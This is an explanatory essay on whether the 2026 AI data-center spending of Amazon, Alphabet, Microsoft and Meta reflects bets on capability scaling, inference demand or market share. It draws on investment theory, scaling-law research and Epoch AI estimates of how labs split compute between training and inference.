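# What AI Data-Center Spending Bets On: Capability Scaling, Inference Demand or Market Share

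## The spending and the three beliefs it could express

AI data-center spending is the money technology companies put into the buildings, power equipment and chips that run artificial intelligence. Four American companies account for a very large part of it: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent). Together they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, most of it for AI. Accountants call this spending capital expenditure, or capex, and record it separately from wages, electricity and other running costs because the assets are used for years.

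Many observers treat the size of these budgets as evidence about the technology. They argue that AI models have improved largely through scaling, which means training them with more and more computing power. The companies that spend the most employ or work closely with many of the people who train the models, so they should know better than outsiders whether scaling still works. On this view, they would be unlikely to spend so much unless they expected scaling to continue.

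A company might spend heavily on AI data centers because it expects more computing power to produce more capable models, because it expects people to use existing models more, or because it fears losing cloud customers to a rival with more capacity. Any of these beliefs could lead to a very large budget, so spending alone is doubtful evidence that a company is betting on scaling. The three beliefs also imply quite different things about where AI is heading.

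### Training, serving and ownership

Developers build models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes and extends what the model can do. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. The final training run produces the released model, but developers also need a great deal of compute (computing capacity for AI) for experiments and for generating training data. R&D compute covers all of this work, including the final run.

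Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to produce output. A developer trains a model once but runs it for every request, so inference compute grows with the number of users and the amount of work in each request.

The organizations that train models often do not own the machines they use. Companies with very large fleets of data centers are called hyperscalers, a term that sometimes includes Oracle as well as the four companies above. Alphabet mostly builds its own data centers but also leases some, and it runs both Nvidia's chips and its own, called TPUs. Alphabet and Meta each have an in-house frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs that rent capacity from others. Both have made multi-year, multi-gigawatt commitments to use Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Millward's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026). *The finances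 of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

When a lab rents data-center capacity from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler records the rent as revenue and the chips and building as capex. A hyperscaler that builds for such a tenant has to judge whether the tenant will pay, but it doesn't need a view on training.

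### The size of the spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the four companies' reported spending for the third quarter of 2026 and got just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' full-year guidance, the forecast they give investors, rose steeply in the first half of 2026 and has barely moved since July.

| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026, start of the year | Guidance for 2026, October |
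|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | about $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites an S&P Global analyst's figures for spending on technology infrastructure as a whole: $404 billion in 2025, $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

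The spending has begun to exceed the cash that operations generate. In the third quarter, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was negative $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow was also negative in the previous quarter. Alphabet more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

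Amazon has gone further in the same direction. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion for the preceding twelve months. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year before, and attributed the change mainly to investment in AI. Meta's free cash flow for the quarter was negative $2.1 billion. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow for the latest twelve months at $62.4 billion, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

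At this level of spending, being wrong would do more financial damage, since some of the companies now have to borrow or sell shares to keep building. Capex is only part of the reason they need outside funding. Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% even though its operating income rose 30%, partly because it was stocking up on TPU systems to sell to other companies and partly because it paid a European Commission fine. Those TPU systems count as inventory, not capex, even though the buyers will use them for AI.

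### What a capex figure contains

Capex can go toward chips that are out of date in a few years or buildings that outlast several generations of chips. Alphabet's finance chief told investors that about 65% of the company's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

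Servers and buildings call for different forecasts. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in July that servers and networking equipment break even in less than three years and that a data center can earn money for more than 30, as Millward reported. He expects each building to house five or six generations of servers. If those figures hold, buying a server requires confidence about only the next few years, while constructing a building requires confidence that people will want some kind of computing for decades. Neither requires a view on how much better models will be in 2035. However, Jassy has an incentive to present the payback as quick, and the figure is a projection for equipment that Amazon has only recently installed.

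Most of the spending on a data center comes at the start. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. If the owner's original plan for the site failed, the owner would still have good reason to keep it running for any customer who covered the operating cost.

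Some of the capex is not for AI. Amazon's total covers its warehouses and delivery network, and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that the $220 billion plan includes robots and satellites. Fitzgerald puts the third-quarter capex of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division, at $51.1 billion, about 65% of Amazon's $78.7 billion. AWS itself also sells plenty of ordinary storage and computing alongside AI.

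Accounting conventions also change the totals slightly. Meta's forecast includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Fitzgerald also includes such leases in Amazon's figure, which is $75.9 billion in other accounts of the same quarter.

Prices matter more. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy attributed the extra $20 billion to more expensive components, mainly memory. By his account, Amazon was paying 10% more for roughly the same equipment, so the increase doesn't show that its plans had become more ambitious since February. But $20 billion is only a little over a fifth of the planned increase from Amazon's 2025 capex of $128 billion. The February plan may already have allowed for some inflation, so prices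 could account for a larger share. Epoch AI's estimates also point to memory as a source of rising costs. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Part of that rise could reflect designs that use more memory per chip, as well as higher prices.

A shrinking share of this spending goes to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, compares Nvidia's revenue from hyperscale customers with the capex of the five largest cloud operators. In the quarter to June 2026, the operators spent $181.5 billion, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was $48.7 billion, or 26.8 cents per dollar of capex, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. At the earlier share, it would have been about $60 billion. Alphabet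 and Amazon now design their own AI chips, so the compute bought per dollar has not necessarily fallen by the same amount. But the ratio shows that total capex is a poor measure of how many Nvidia processors the operators buy.

Timing can lower a spending forecast. In October, Microsoft cut its expected spending for calendar 2026 from $175 billion to about $170 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) recounts that its finance chief, Amy Hood, had pointed to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply. Neither Microsoft's cut nor Amazon's increase required a change in the company's confidence in AI. Even a spending total that excluded warehouses and the effects of price changes and delays would be consistent with more than one belief about AI.

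### Three bets

A **capability bet** is spending that pays off only if more training compute keeps producing more valuable models. Servers that Meta buys to train a successor to Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, would be an example. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented that model in the third-quarter results of Meta (2026) as a step toward "personal superintelligence for everyone", and Gerut describes the company as racing its rivals to develop the most advanced models. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, a cluster sized for the next run would lose its original purpose, though Meta could still use many of the machines for other work. Meta has told investors that its Muse models take a lot of compute to run, so some of its capex already goes toward serving users.

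An **inference bet** is spending that pays off if use of AI models grows, whether or not larger training runs keep improving the models. An example is Amazon's purchases of servers for Bedrock, an AWS service through which customers run models from many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and that the volume of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, grew nearly seventeenfold. Amazon earns money on Bedrock whichever developer's model a customer picks. Jassy expects at least half a dozen comparably good models within a few years, and Millward notes that Amazon's AI business has grown without a frontier model of its own. A server bought for Bedrock can repay its cost even if next year's models are no better than this year's, as long as requests keep coming. But better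 models attract more use, so a forecast of demand may include a forecast of capability.

A **market-share bet** is spending that a company justifies by the customers and profits it would lose to rivals if it did not build. For example, Amazon might build a new AWS data center for corporate customers who already keep their databases and files with it and now want to run AI next to them. Jassy told investors that customers who spend on AI also buy more of AWS's core services, such as storage and networking. If Amazon had no room for the AI work, a customer might take it to Microsoft or Google and later move its databases and files too. The data center could therefore be worth its cost even if the AI work itself earned little. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the October earnings call, reports that Jassy also said AWS must invest to keep its leading position.

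Two of these examples come from the same company, and the same server could be part of both. A manager who approves a purchase may hold all three beliefs at once, and no published account records how much weight each one gets.

### Two kinds of plateau

People who doubt that scaling will continue often say that AI is reaching a plateau, which can mean either of two claims of very different strength. In a pretraining plateau, larger pretraining runs no longer yield gains worth their cost. This definition is partly economic, since a run ten times the size of the last one may still produce a slightly better model. Cheaper chips or more paying users could make the same run worthwhile again.

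In a capability plateau, models stop improving by any method, including pretraining, reinforcement learning, better data, better algorithms and more computation on each answer. A pretraining plateau could happen without a capability plateau, because models could keep improving by the other methods.

A capability bet on ever larger pretraining runs fails if pretraining plateaus. A bet on training compute in general may survive, since developers could move the machines to reinforcement learning. An inference bet can do well in a pretraining plateau, and even better if developers respond by having models compute for longer on each request. It could even survive a capability plateau as long as companies kept finding new work for existing models. A market-share bet depends on whether customers would leave for a rival if their supplier ran short of capacity, which they might do whether or not models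 were still improving.

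## What investment theory says a spending total can reveal

Economists have a standard theory of how firms decide what to build. Working backward from this theory shows how much an observer can infer about a firm's beliefs from the amount it spends.

### The investment rule

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes the net present value rule that business schools usually teach, under which a firm should go ahead with a project if the cash it expects to receive, measured in present value, equals or exceeds what the project costs. "Present value" means that money arriving later counts for less, because the firm could have earned a return on it in the meantime. To get an expected value, the firm multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

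*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, gives a simplified year-by-year version of the rule for data centers. The investment pays if

AI revenue in the year ≥ capex ÷ L + operating costs + r × K

where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested and r is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. Epoch AI's estimates for a typical one-gigawatt site were $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the average useful life were eight years and investors required 10%, the site would need about $9.5 billion of revenue in its first year. With a five-year life it would need $12.3 billion. The calculation is the same whether the revenue comes from training or from inference.

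### Three firms with one budget

Suppose a hypothetical site costs $40 billion and the present value of its return depends on how AI develops. The site returns $70 billion if scaling keeps improving AI capabilities, $50 billion if scaling stalls but AI use grows, and $15 billion if neither happens. Three firms are considering the site, and each assigns its own probabilities to these outcomes.

| Firm | Scaling pays ($70bn) | Scaling stalls, use grows ($50bn) | Neither ($15bn) | Expected return |
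|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $51.5bn |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | $45bn |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $34.5bn |

Firm A expects scaling to continue. Firm B thinks it will probably stall, but expects people to use AI more anyway. Both expect to get back more than $40 billion, so both build data centers.

Firm C expects to lose $5.5 billion on the site, but it would lose $8 billion of existing profit from its cloud business if it had no capacity to offer customers. C builds too, because the expected loss from building is smaller. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes hyperscaler capex as partly defensive in this way, but adds that defensive capex can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return. In the example, C would be better off if neither it nor its rivals had built.

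An outsider sees only that each firm has spent $40 billion. An outsider who initially thought a firm was equally likely to hold A's beliefs or B's has no reason to change that view after seeing the spending, because a firm with either set of beliefs would have built. Even a firm certain that scaling will fail would still build if it thought the chance of growing use was above about 71%.

A higher price would rule out some beliefs. At $48 billion, A would still build and B wouldn't. But a firm that gave scaling no chance and was 95% sure that use would grow would also build, because it would expect a return of $48.25 billion. Building at the higher price requires more optimism about either scaling or use. It would require some belief in scaling only if the site cost more than $50 billion, the most it can return without scaling. For a firm with $8 billion of cloud profit to protect, that threshold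 would be $58 billion. Nobody knows the threshold for real data centers, because it depends on how much people will eventually pay to use AI.

Economists face this problem whenever they try to infer beliefs from behavior. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, points out that a choice depends on both what people want and what they expect, and that many combinations of the two lead to the same choice. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. Proposers often offer an even split, which experimenters had taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, who combine one of two aims (maximizing their own money, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with one of three expectations about which offers the other player will accept.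 Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money.

Economists often get around the problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski finds this implausible in general, because people making decisions have to learn about the world from limited data, just as economists do. The argument that AI insiders must know whether scaling works depends on a similar assumption. A company with a frontier lab knows the results of its own training runs, which outsiders mostly don't, but it still has to extrapolate to larger runs that nobody has tried. So even if an observer could establish that a company believed in scaling, the company might be wrong.

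Manski's remedy is to ask people directly for their probabilities. This would help with AI spending too, but executives usually discuss their expectations with investors, and they want those investors to keep funding the construction.

### A site for training only

The three firms can also consider a second $40 billion site, suitable only for training. It returns $80 billion if scaling pays, $25 billion if scaling stalls but use grows, and $5 billion if scaling stalls and use doesn't grow. A values it at $52 billion, slightly more than the general-purpose site. B values it at $26.5 billion and C at $20.5 billion, so neither would build it. C would turn it down even if it somehow protected the $8 billion of cloud profit.

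The type of asset a firm buys can reveal more than the amount it spends. With these returns, a firm prefers the training-only site to the general-purpose one only if it thinks scaling has a better than even chance of paying off. The general-purpose site is compatible with any probability that scaling pays off, including zero.

The reverse inference, from a purchase of flexible equipment to doubt about scaling, is much weaker. If A lowered its probability of scaling from 60% to 57% and added the difference to the worst outcome, it would switch to the general-purpose site even though it still thought scaling would probably pay.

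### Waiting and flexibility

Pindyck mainly criticizes the net present value rule, which he argues gives wrong answers when a firm can't recover its money after investing and could have waited for more information first. In his example, a firm can spend $800 to build a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300, so the firm should build under the usual rule. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the net present value is $386. The firm gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory worth less than its cost if the price falls.

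The $86 difference is the value of being able to wait. Economists call this option value because the firm is like the holder of a financial option, who has the right but not the obligation to buy a share at a fixed price. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) derives the best time to invest when benefits and costs both change unpredictably, and its simulations show that the value of waiting can be significant.

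Firm A has a similar choice. Building the general-purpose site now gives it an expected profit of $11.5 billion. If it could instead wait a year, learn which outcome was coming, and build only if the site would be profitable, that option would be worth about $17.3 billion today at a 10% interest rate. So A should build now only if a year's delay would cost it more than $5.8 billion in other ways, or if it would learn much less in a year than the example assumes.

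Pindyck notes that firms sometimes have to invest quickly to get in before a competitor, and that the more a firm would lose by waiting, the less irreversibility should affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race to build artificial general intelligence. Great uncertainty would normally favor delay, but the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. The paper assumes that the winner would gain decisive economic and military dominance. A cloud company that risks losing customers faces much milder pressure, but its decision to build now may still reflect fear of a rival more than confidence in the technology.

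A firm that can't delay an investment can build something that will be useful in several futures. Van Mieghem (1998), in *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources*, studies a firm that makes two products and must choose its equipment before it knows the demand for either. It can buy dedicated equipment for each product, or flexible equipment that costs more and can make both. Flexible equipment hedges against demand shifting from one product to the other. Van Mieghem shows that flexible equipment can be worth buying even when demand for the two products always rises and falls together. If their profit margins differ, a firm that is short of capacity can use the flexible equipment for the more profitable product.

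Training and inference can be the two products. If an owner can move compute between them at little cost, the compute is fungible capacity, and the owner can build before knowing which will be worth more. In the invented example, B values the general-purpose site $18.5 billion more than the training-only one, C values it $14 billion more, and A would pay nothing extra for it.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described this kind of planning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. The interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, took place at Fairwater 2, a new data center near Atlanta. Microsoft had tried to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, and it had connected the site to others so that a single training job could run across them. When asked whether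 this was a big bet on scaling, Nadella said Microsoft would use the site for large training jobs and then for generating data and for inference. He also warned against building for one model's design, because a single technical breakthrough could make the whole network layout obsolete.

The interview also covered Microsoft's decision in the second half of 2024 to give up sites it was going to lease, which rivals then took. Dylan Patel's firm lowered its forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5. Nadella explained that he wanted a fleet that could do every kind of AI work in many parts of the world, and that he didn't want to own too much equipment from one generation of chips. He also said he was optimistic that scaling would continue to work. This was his own account of a decision that had benefited rivals, but it fits the theory. A company can cut its building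 plans to preserve its options without having lost confidence in scaling.

### How expected use affects training

The three-firm example treats scaling and growing use as separate outcomes, but in practice, how much a developer should spend on training depends partly on how much use it expects.

A developer can often reach the same quality with a large model or with a smaller one that it trains on more data. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, estimates a model's prediction error as

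error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other values to the results of past training runs. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. For a fixed training budget, the law implies that developers should increase N and D at roughly the same rate, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

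The law ignores the cost of serving the model afterward. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add it. They hold the model's quality fixed and look for the N and D that minimize total compute over its lifetime:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

Here S is the number of tokens the model will process for users. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter in training and two in serving, because training also includes a step that adjusts the parameters. The more use a developer expects, the more it gains from a model with fewer parameters (a smaller N), but it must then train that model on more tokens (a larger D) to keep the quality the same.

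Sardana and colleagues estimate that a developer planning a 13-billion-parameter model and expecting to serve 2 trillion tokens could save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. A developer expecting to serve 10 trillion tokens could save 28% by replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. By the formula, the smaller model takes about 29% more compute to train and about 55% less to serve. The developer would train with more compute because it expected heavy use, but an outsider who saw only the larger training run might mistake it for a bet on capability.

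The effect is larger in dollars than in operations. Chips do much less useful work per second when generating an answer than in training, so each operation costs more. Sardana and colleagues compare a 70-billion-parameter model that follows the Chinchilla law with two models of the same quality, one chosen to minimize compute and the other to minimize cost, assuming 2 trillion tokens of use. The Chinchilla model needs only 1.3% more compute than the compute-minimizing model, but it costs 36% more than the cost-minimizing one. This calculation assumes that chips reach 1% of their theoretical speed when generating text and 50% in training. The 1% figure is a low estimate from 2022, so the cost gap may be smaller on current systems.

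The method requires a developer to forecast use before training begins. It also assumes that the developer has plenty of training data and that use depends only on the model's quality, although small models respond faster and might attract more users. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test whether small models keep improving with extra data, and found no point at which they stopped. But the largest had only 6 billion parameters, and the improvements at extreme amounts of data were smaller than the usual scaling law predicts.

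*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to models that make several attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a fixed serving budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues fit their formulas to more than 100 models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and find that the best choice is a much smaller model, trained on far more data, than the Chinchilla law recommends.

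However, their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, argues that this can mislead a company deciding where to spend, because a user normally receives one answer. The company would also need a way to pick out the right attempt, and building one costs money. Emadi proposes adding up the costs of development, later updates and every query over the system's lifetime. The best division of spending then depends partly on how many queries the company expects.

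### How much to spend on each

Ege Erdil argues in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that a lab should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference. He starts from the coincidence that a year of inference at OpenAI took roughly as much compute as training a model. OpenAI was then generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute to process as a token generated during inference.

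His explanation is that labs can trade training compute for inference compute. As a rule of thumb, a lab can use ten times as much compute in training and a tenth as much in inference, or the reverse, and give users the same performance. For example, a lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each instead, which would cut its total from 101 units to 20.

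The exact division depends on the rate of exchange. Suppose that raising training compute by β orders of magnitude (factors of ten) reduces the inference compute a lab needs by α orders of magnitude. The cheapest division is then

share for training = α / (α + β)

share for inference = β / (α + β)

To derive this, Erdil writes training compute as T and inference compute as I, and considers small changes in both that keep performance constant. Raising T by a small percentage lowers I by α/β times that percentage. Where total compute is lowest, the extra training compute equals the inference compute saved, so βT = αI, which gives the shares.

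For example, if ten times as much training compute lets a lab cut inference compute a hundredfold, then β is 1 and α is 2. A lab with 300 units of compute should then use 200 for training and 100 for inference. Because the shares change slowly as the exchange rate changes, one kind of compute would be more than ten times the other only if α were more than ten times β, or less than a tenth of it. Erdil finds no evidence for rates that extreme.

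The formula also suggests that if pretraining plateaued, so that a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the need for inference compute by only 0.2 orders of magnitude, the training share would fall to about 17%. The lab's total compute could still grow if usage grew, because the formula determines only the shares.

Erdil thinks the argument is most likely to fail if labs run out of ways to make inference cheaper by using more compute for training. Such labs might still use most of their compute for inference. His calculation leaves out the experiments that precede a final training run, the possibility that memory speed limits inference more than training, and the fact that compute bought later is usually cheaper. Like Sardana and colleagues, he assumes that labs can predict demand. Finding out whether labs really divide their compute evenly would require measuring it.

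Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drops the assumption of perfect foresight. He told Patel in February 2026 that a lab has to buy its compute before it knows what demand will be, and that demand then determines how much is left for training. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute and plans to use half for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected, the lab has more compute for training but may lose money, and if demand is higher, it earns more but has less compute for training. A lab could therefore train more than it planned only because it had overestimated its sales.

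Amodei expects neither training's nor inference's share of compute to approach zero. A lab that only trained models would have no revenue to buy more compute, and a lab that only served its current models would fall behind its rivals and lose customers. He also says training has diminishing returns. Raising its share of a $100 billion compute budget from 50% to 70% would make the training budget only 1.4 times as large, and he thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good in inference or in hiring engineers.

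He also explained why a lab might spend less than its beliefs seem to justify. If a lab committed to $1 trillion a year of compute because it expected $1 trillion of revenue, and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. The same could happen if the growth arrived a year late. Because of this risk, a lab could limit its purchases even if it were very confident in scaling. The simple investment rule leaves out the risk because it is based only on expected value.

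### Better models and more demand

Erdil's calculation holds performance fixed, so more training means less inference. If a developer instead uses the extra training to improve performance, training and inference can both grow. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which the failure rate falls as the number of attempts rises, and falls faster with more training data. With little training, four times as many attempts might halve the failure rate, and with more training they might cut it to a quarter. Extra training data stops helping at a limit that depends on how many problems are intrinsically hard. Levi's rule is to spend on training until that limit is near, and then on more attempts. He tested the theory in simulations and on two small real-data tasks, so it is only a rough guide to frontier models.

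Better models can also attract more users and harder tasks. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) compares this with the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. If models become more capable and cheaper to run, people may give them so many more tasks that total inference compute rises.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, argue that doubling an AI developer's compute more than doubles its output, because the developer pays for a training improvement once and benefits from it in every copy of the model it runs. Suppose that doubling the training budget made each copy 20% more productive, and that doubling the inference budget allowed twice as many copies. Output would then be 2.4 times as high. Each investment would make the other more valuable, so the company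 couldn't separate the return on the capability bet from the return on the inference bet.

### What each bet predicts

The bets overlap, but they lead to different expectations about evidence other than the spending total. Bad news about scaling would help test which bet a company is making, but an observer would need to see more than the size of the next training run. A company that loses confidence in larger pretraining runs may move the money to experiments and post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, and OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

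The table shows the pattern each bet would tend to produce if it were a company's main reason for spending. A company with several reasons would show a mix of these patterns.

| Evidence | Capability bet | Inference bet | Market-share bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | Training and experiments keep a large share even when paying customers are waiting | Serving takes a growing share as requests increase | Cloud customers get priority, including those who buy mostly storage and ordinary computing |
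| Hardware | Very large connected clusters that can run one training job | Chips and sites that lower the cost or delay of each request | Equipment that runs many developers' models, close to customers' existing data |
| Contracts | Labs commit to large blocks of capacity in time for their next models | Customers commit to capacity for products that people already use | Cloud companies offer good terms to keep large customers and popular models |
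| Demand | Spending can run well ahead of current revenue | Spending follows use, and new capacity fills quickly at profitable prices | Spending follows rivals' capacity, even when AI services earn little |
| Bad news about scaling | The company cancels or delays its largest training clusters, unless other kinds of training can use them | Spending continues if use keeps growing, with more of it going to serving | Spending continues as long as customers might leave for a rival |

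## Estimates of how AI compute is used

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute between developing models and serving users, so outsiders estimate the split from leaked budgets, stock-market filings and data centers' electricity use. Epoch AI has produced most of the detailed estimates, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

### OpenAI's compute bill

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, based on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, so it counted the full $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion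 of R&D compute, almost three-quarters of the total.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying these gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. For all the models, the central estimate is roughly $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments and other development work.

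The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, and the two-year assumption is a guess. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute if the $1 billion was the whole cost of research compute in 2024, or about 8% if OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years. The bill also leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so it understates how much compute went to serving those models.

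By 2025, OpenAI's compute spending had grown to about $16.3 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes about $8 billion of this, or half, to R&D. On these figures, R&D spending grew by $3 billion in a year and inference spending by $6.5 billion, so inference took roughly two-thirds of the increase. In a separate analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable, Epoch AI instead assumes that inference takes 40% of OpenAI's compute, which would split the increase about evenly between R&D and inference.

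### Final runs at three companies

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, which made it possible to estimate what the final runs cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the formula

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

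Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second takes about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs a little over $2 million. Denain and Wu drew utilization and price at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the estimate varied. They compared each company's R&D spending with the models it released about three months later, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it.

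| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments used to develop those models.

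Three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent less than a quarter of their R&D compute budgets on the runs that produced their released models. This finding looks better supported than the idea that companies following the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

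These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations chips perform, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix problems.

### R&D and inference at other labs

OpenAI's split was even in 2025, but Epoch AI found a larger share for R&D at the three other companies for which it had data.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
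|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the Chinese companies come from their financial filings. Those for Anthropic are based on press reports that it spent $4.1 billion on training and had a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI treated the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. Training and inference together come to $6.8 billion, somewhat less than the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure that Anthropic later reported in its prospectus, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*.

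A high R&D share can simply mean that a company has few customers. Z.ai had $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025, so even a modest research program would have cost far more than inference. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about 74% to about 50% in a year, even though its R&D spending rose by more than half.

### How much compute the largest labs use

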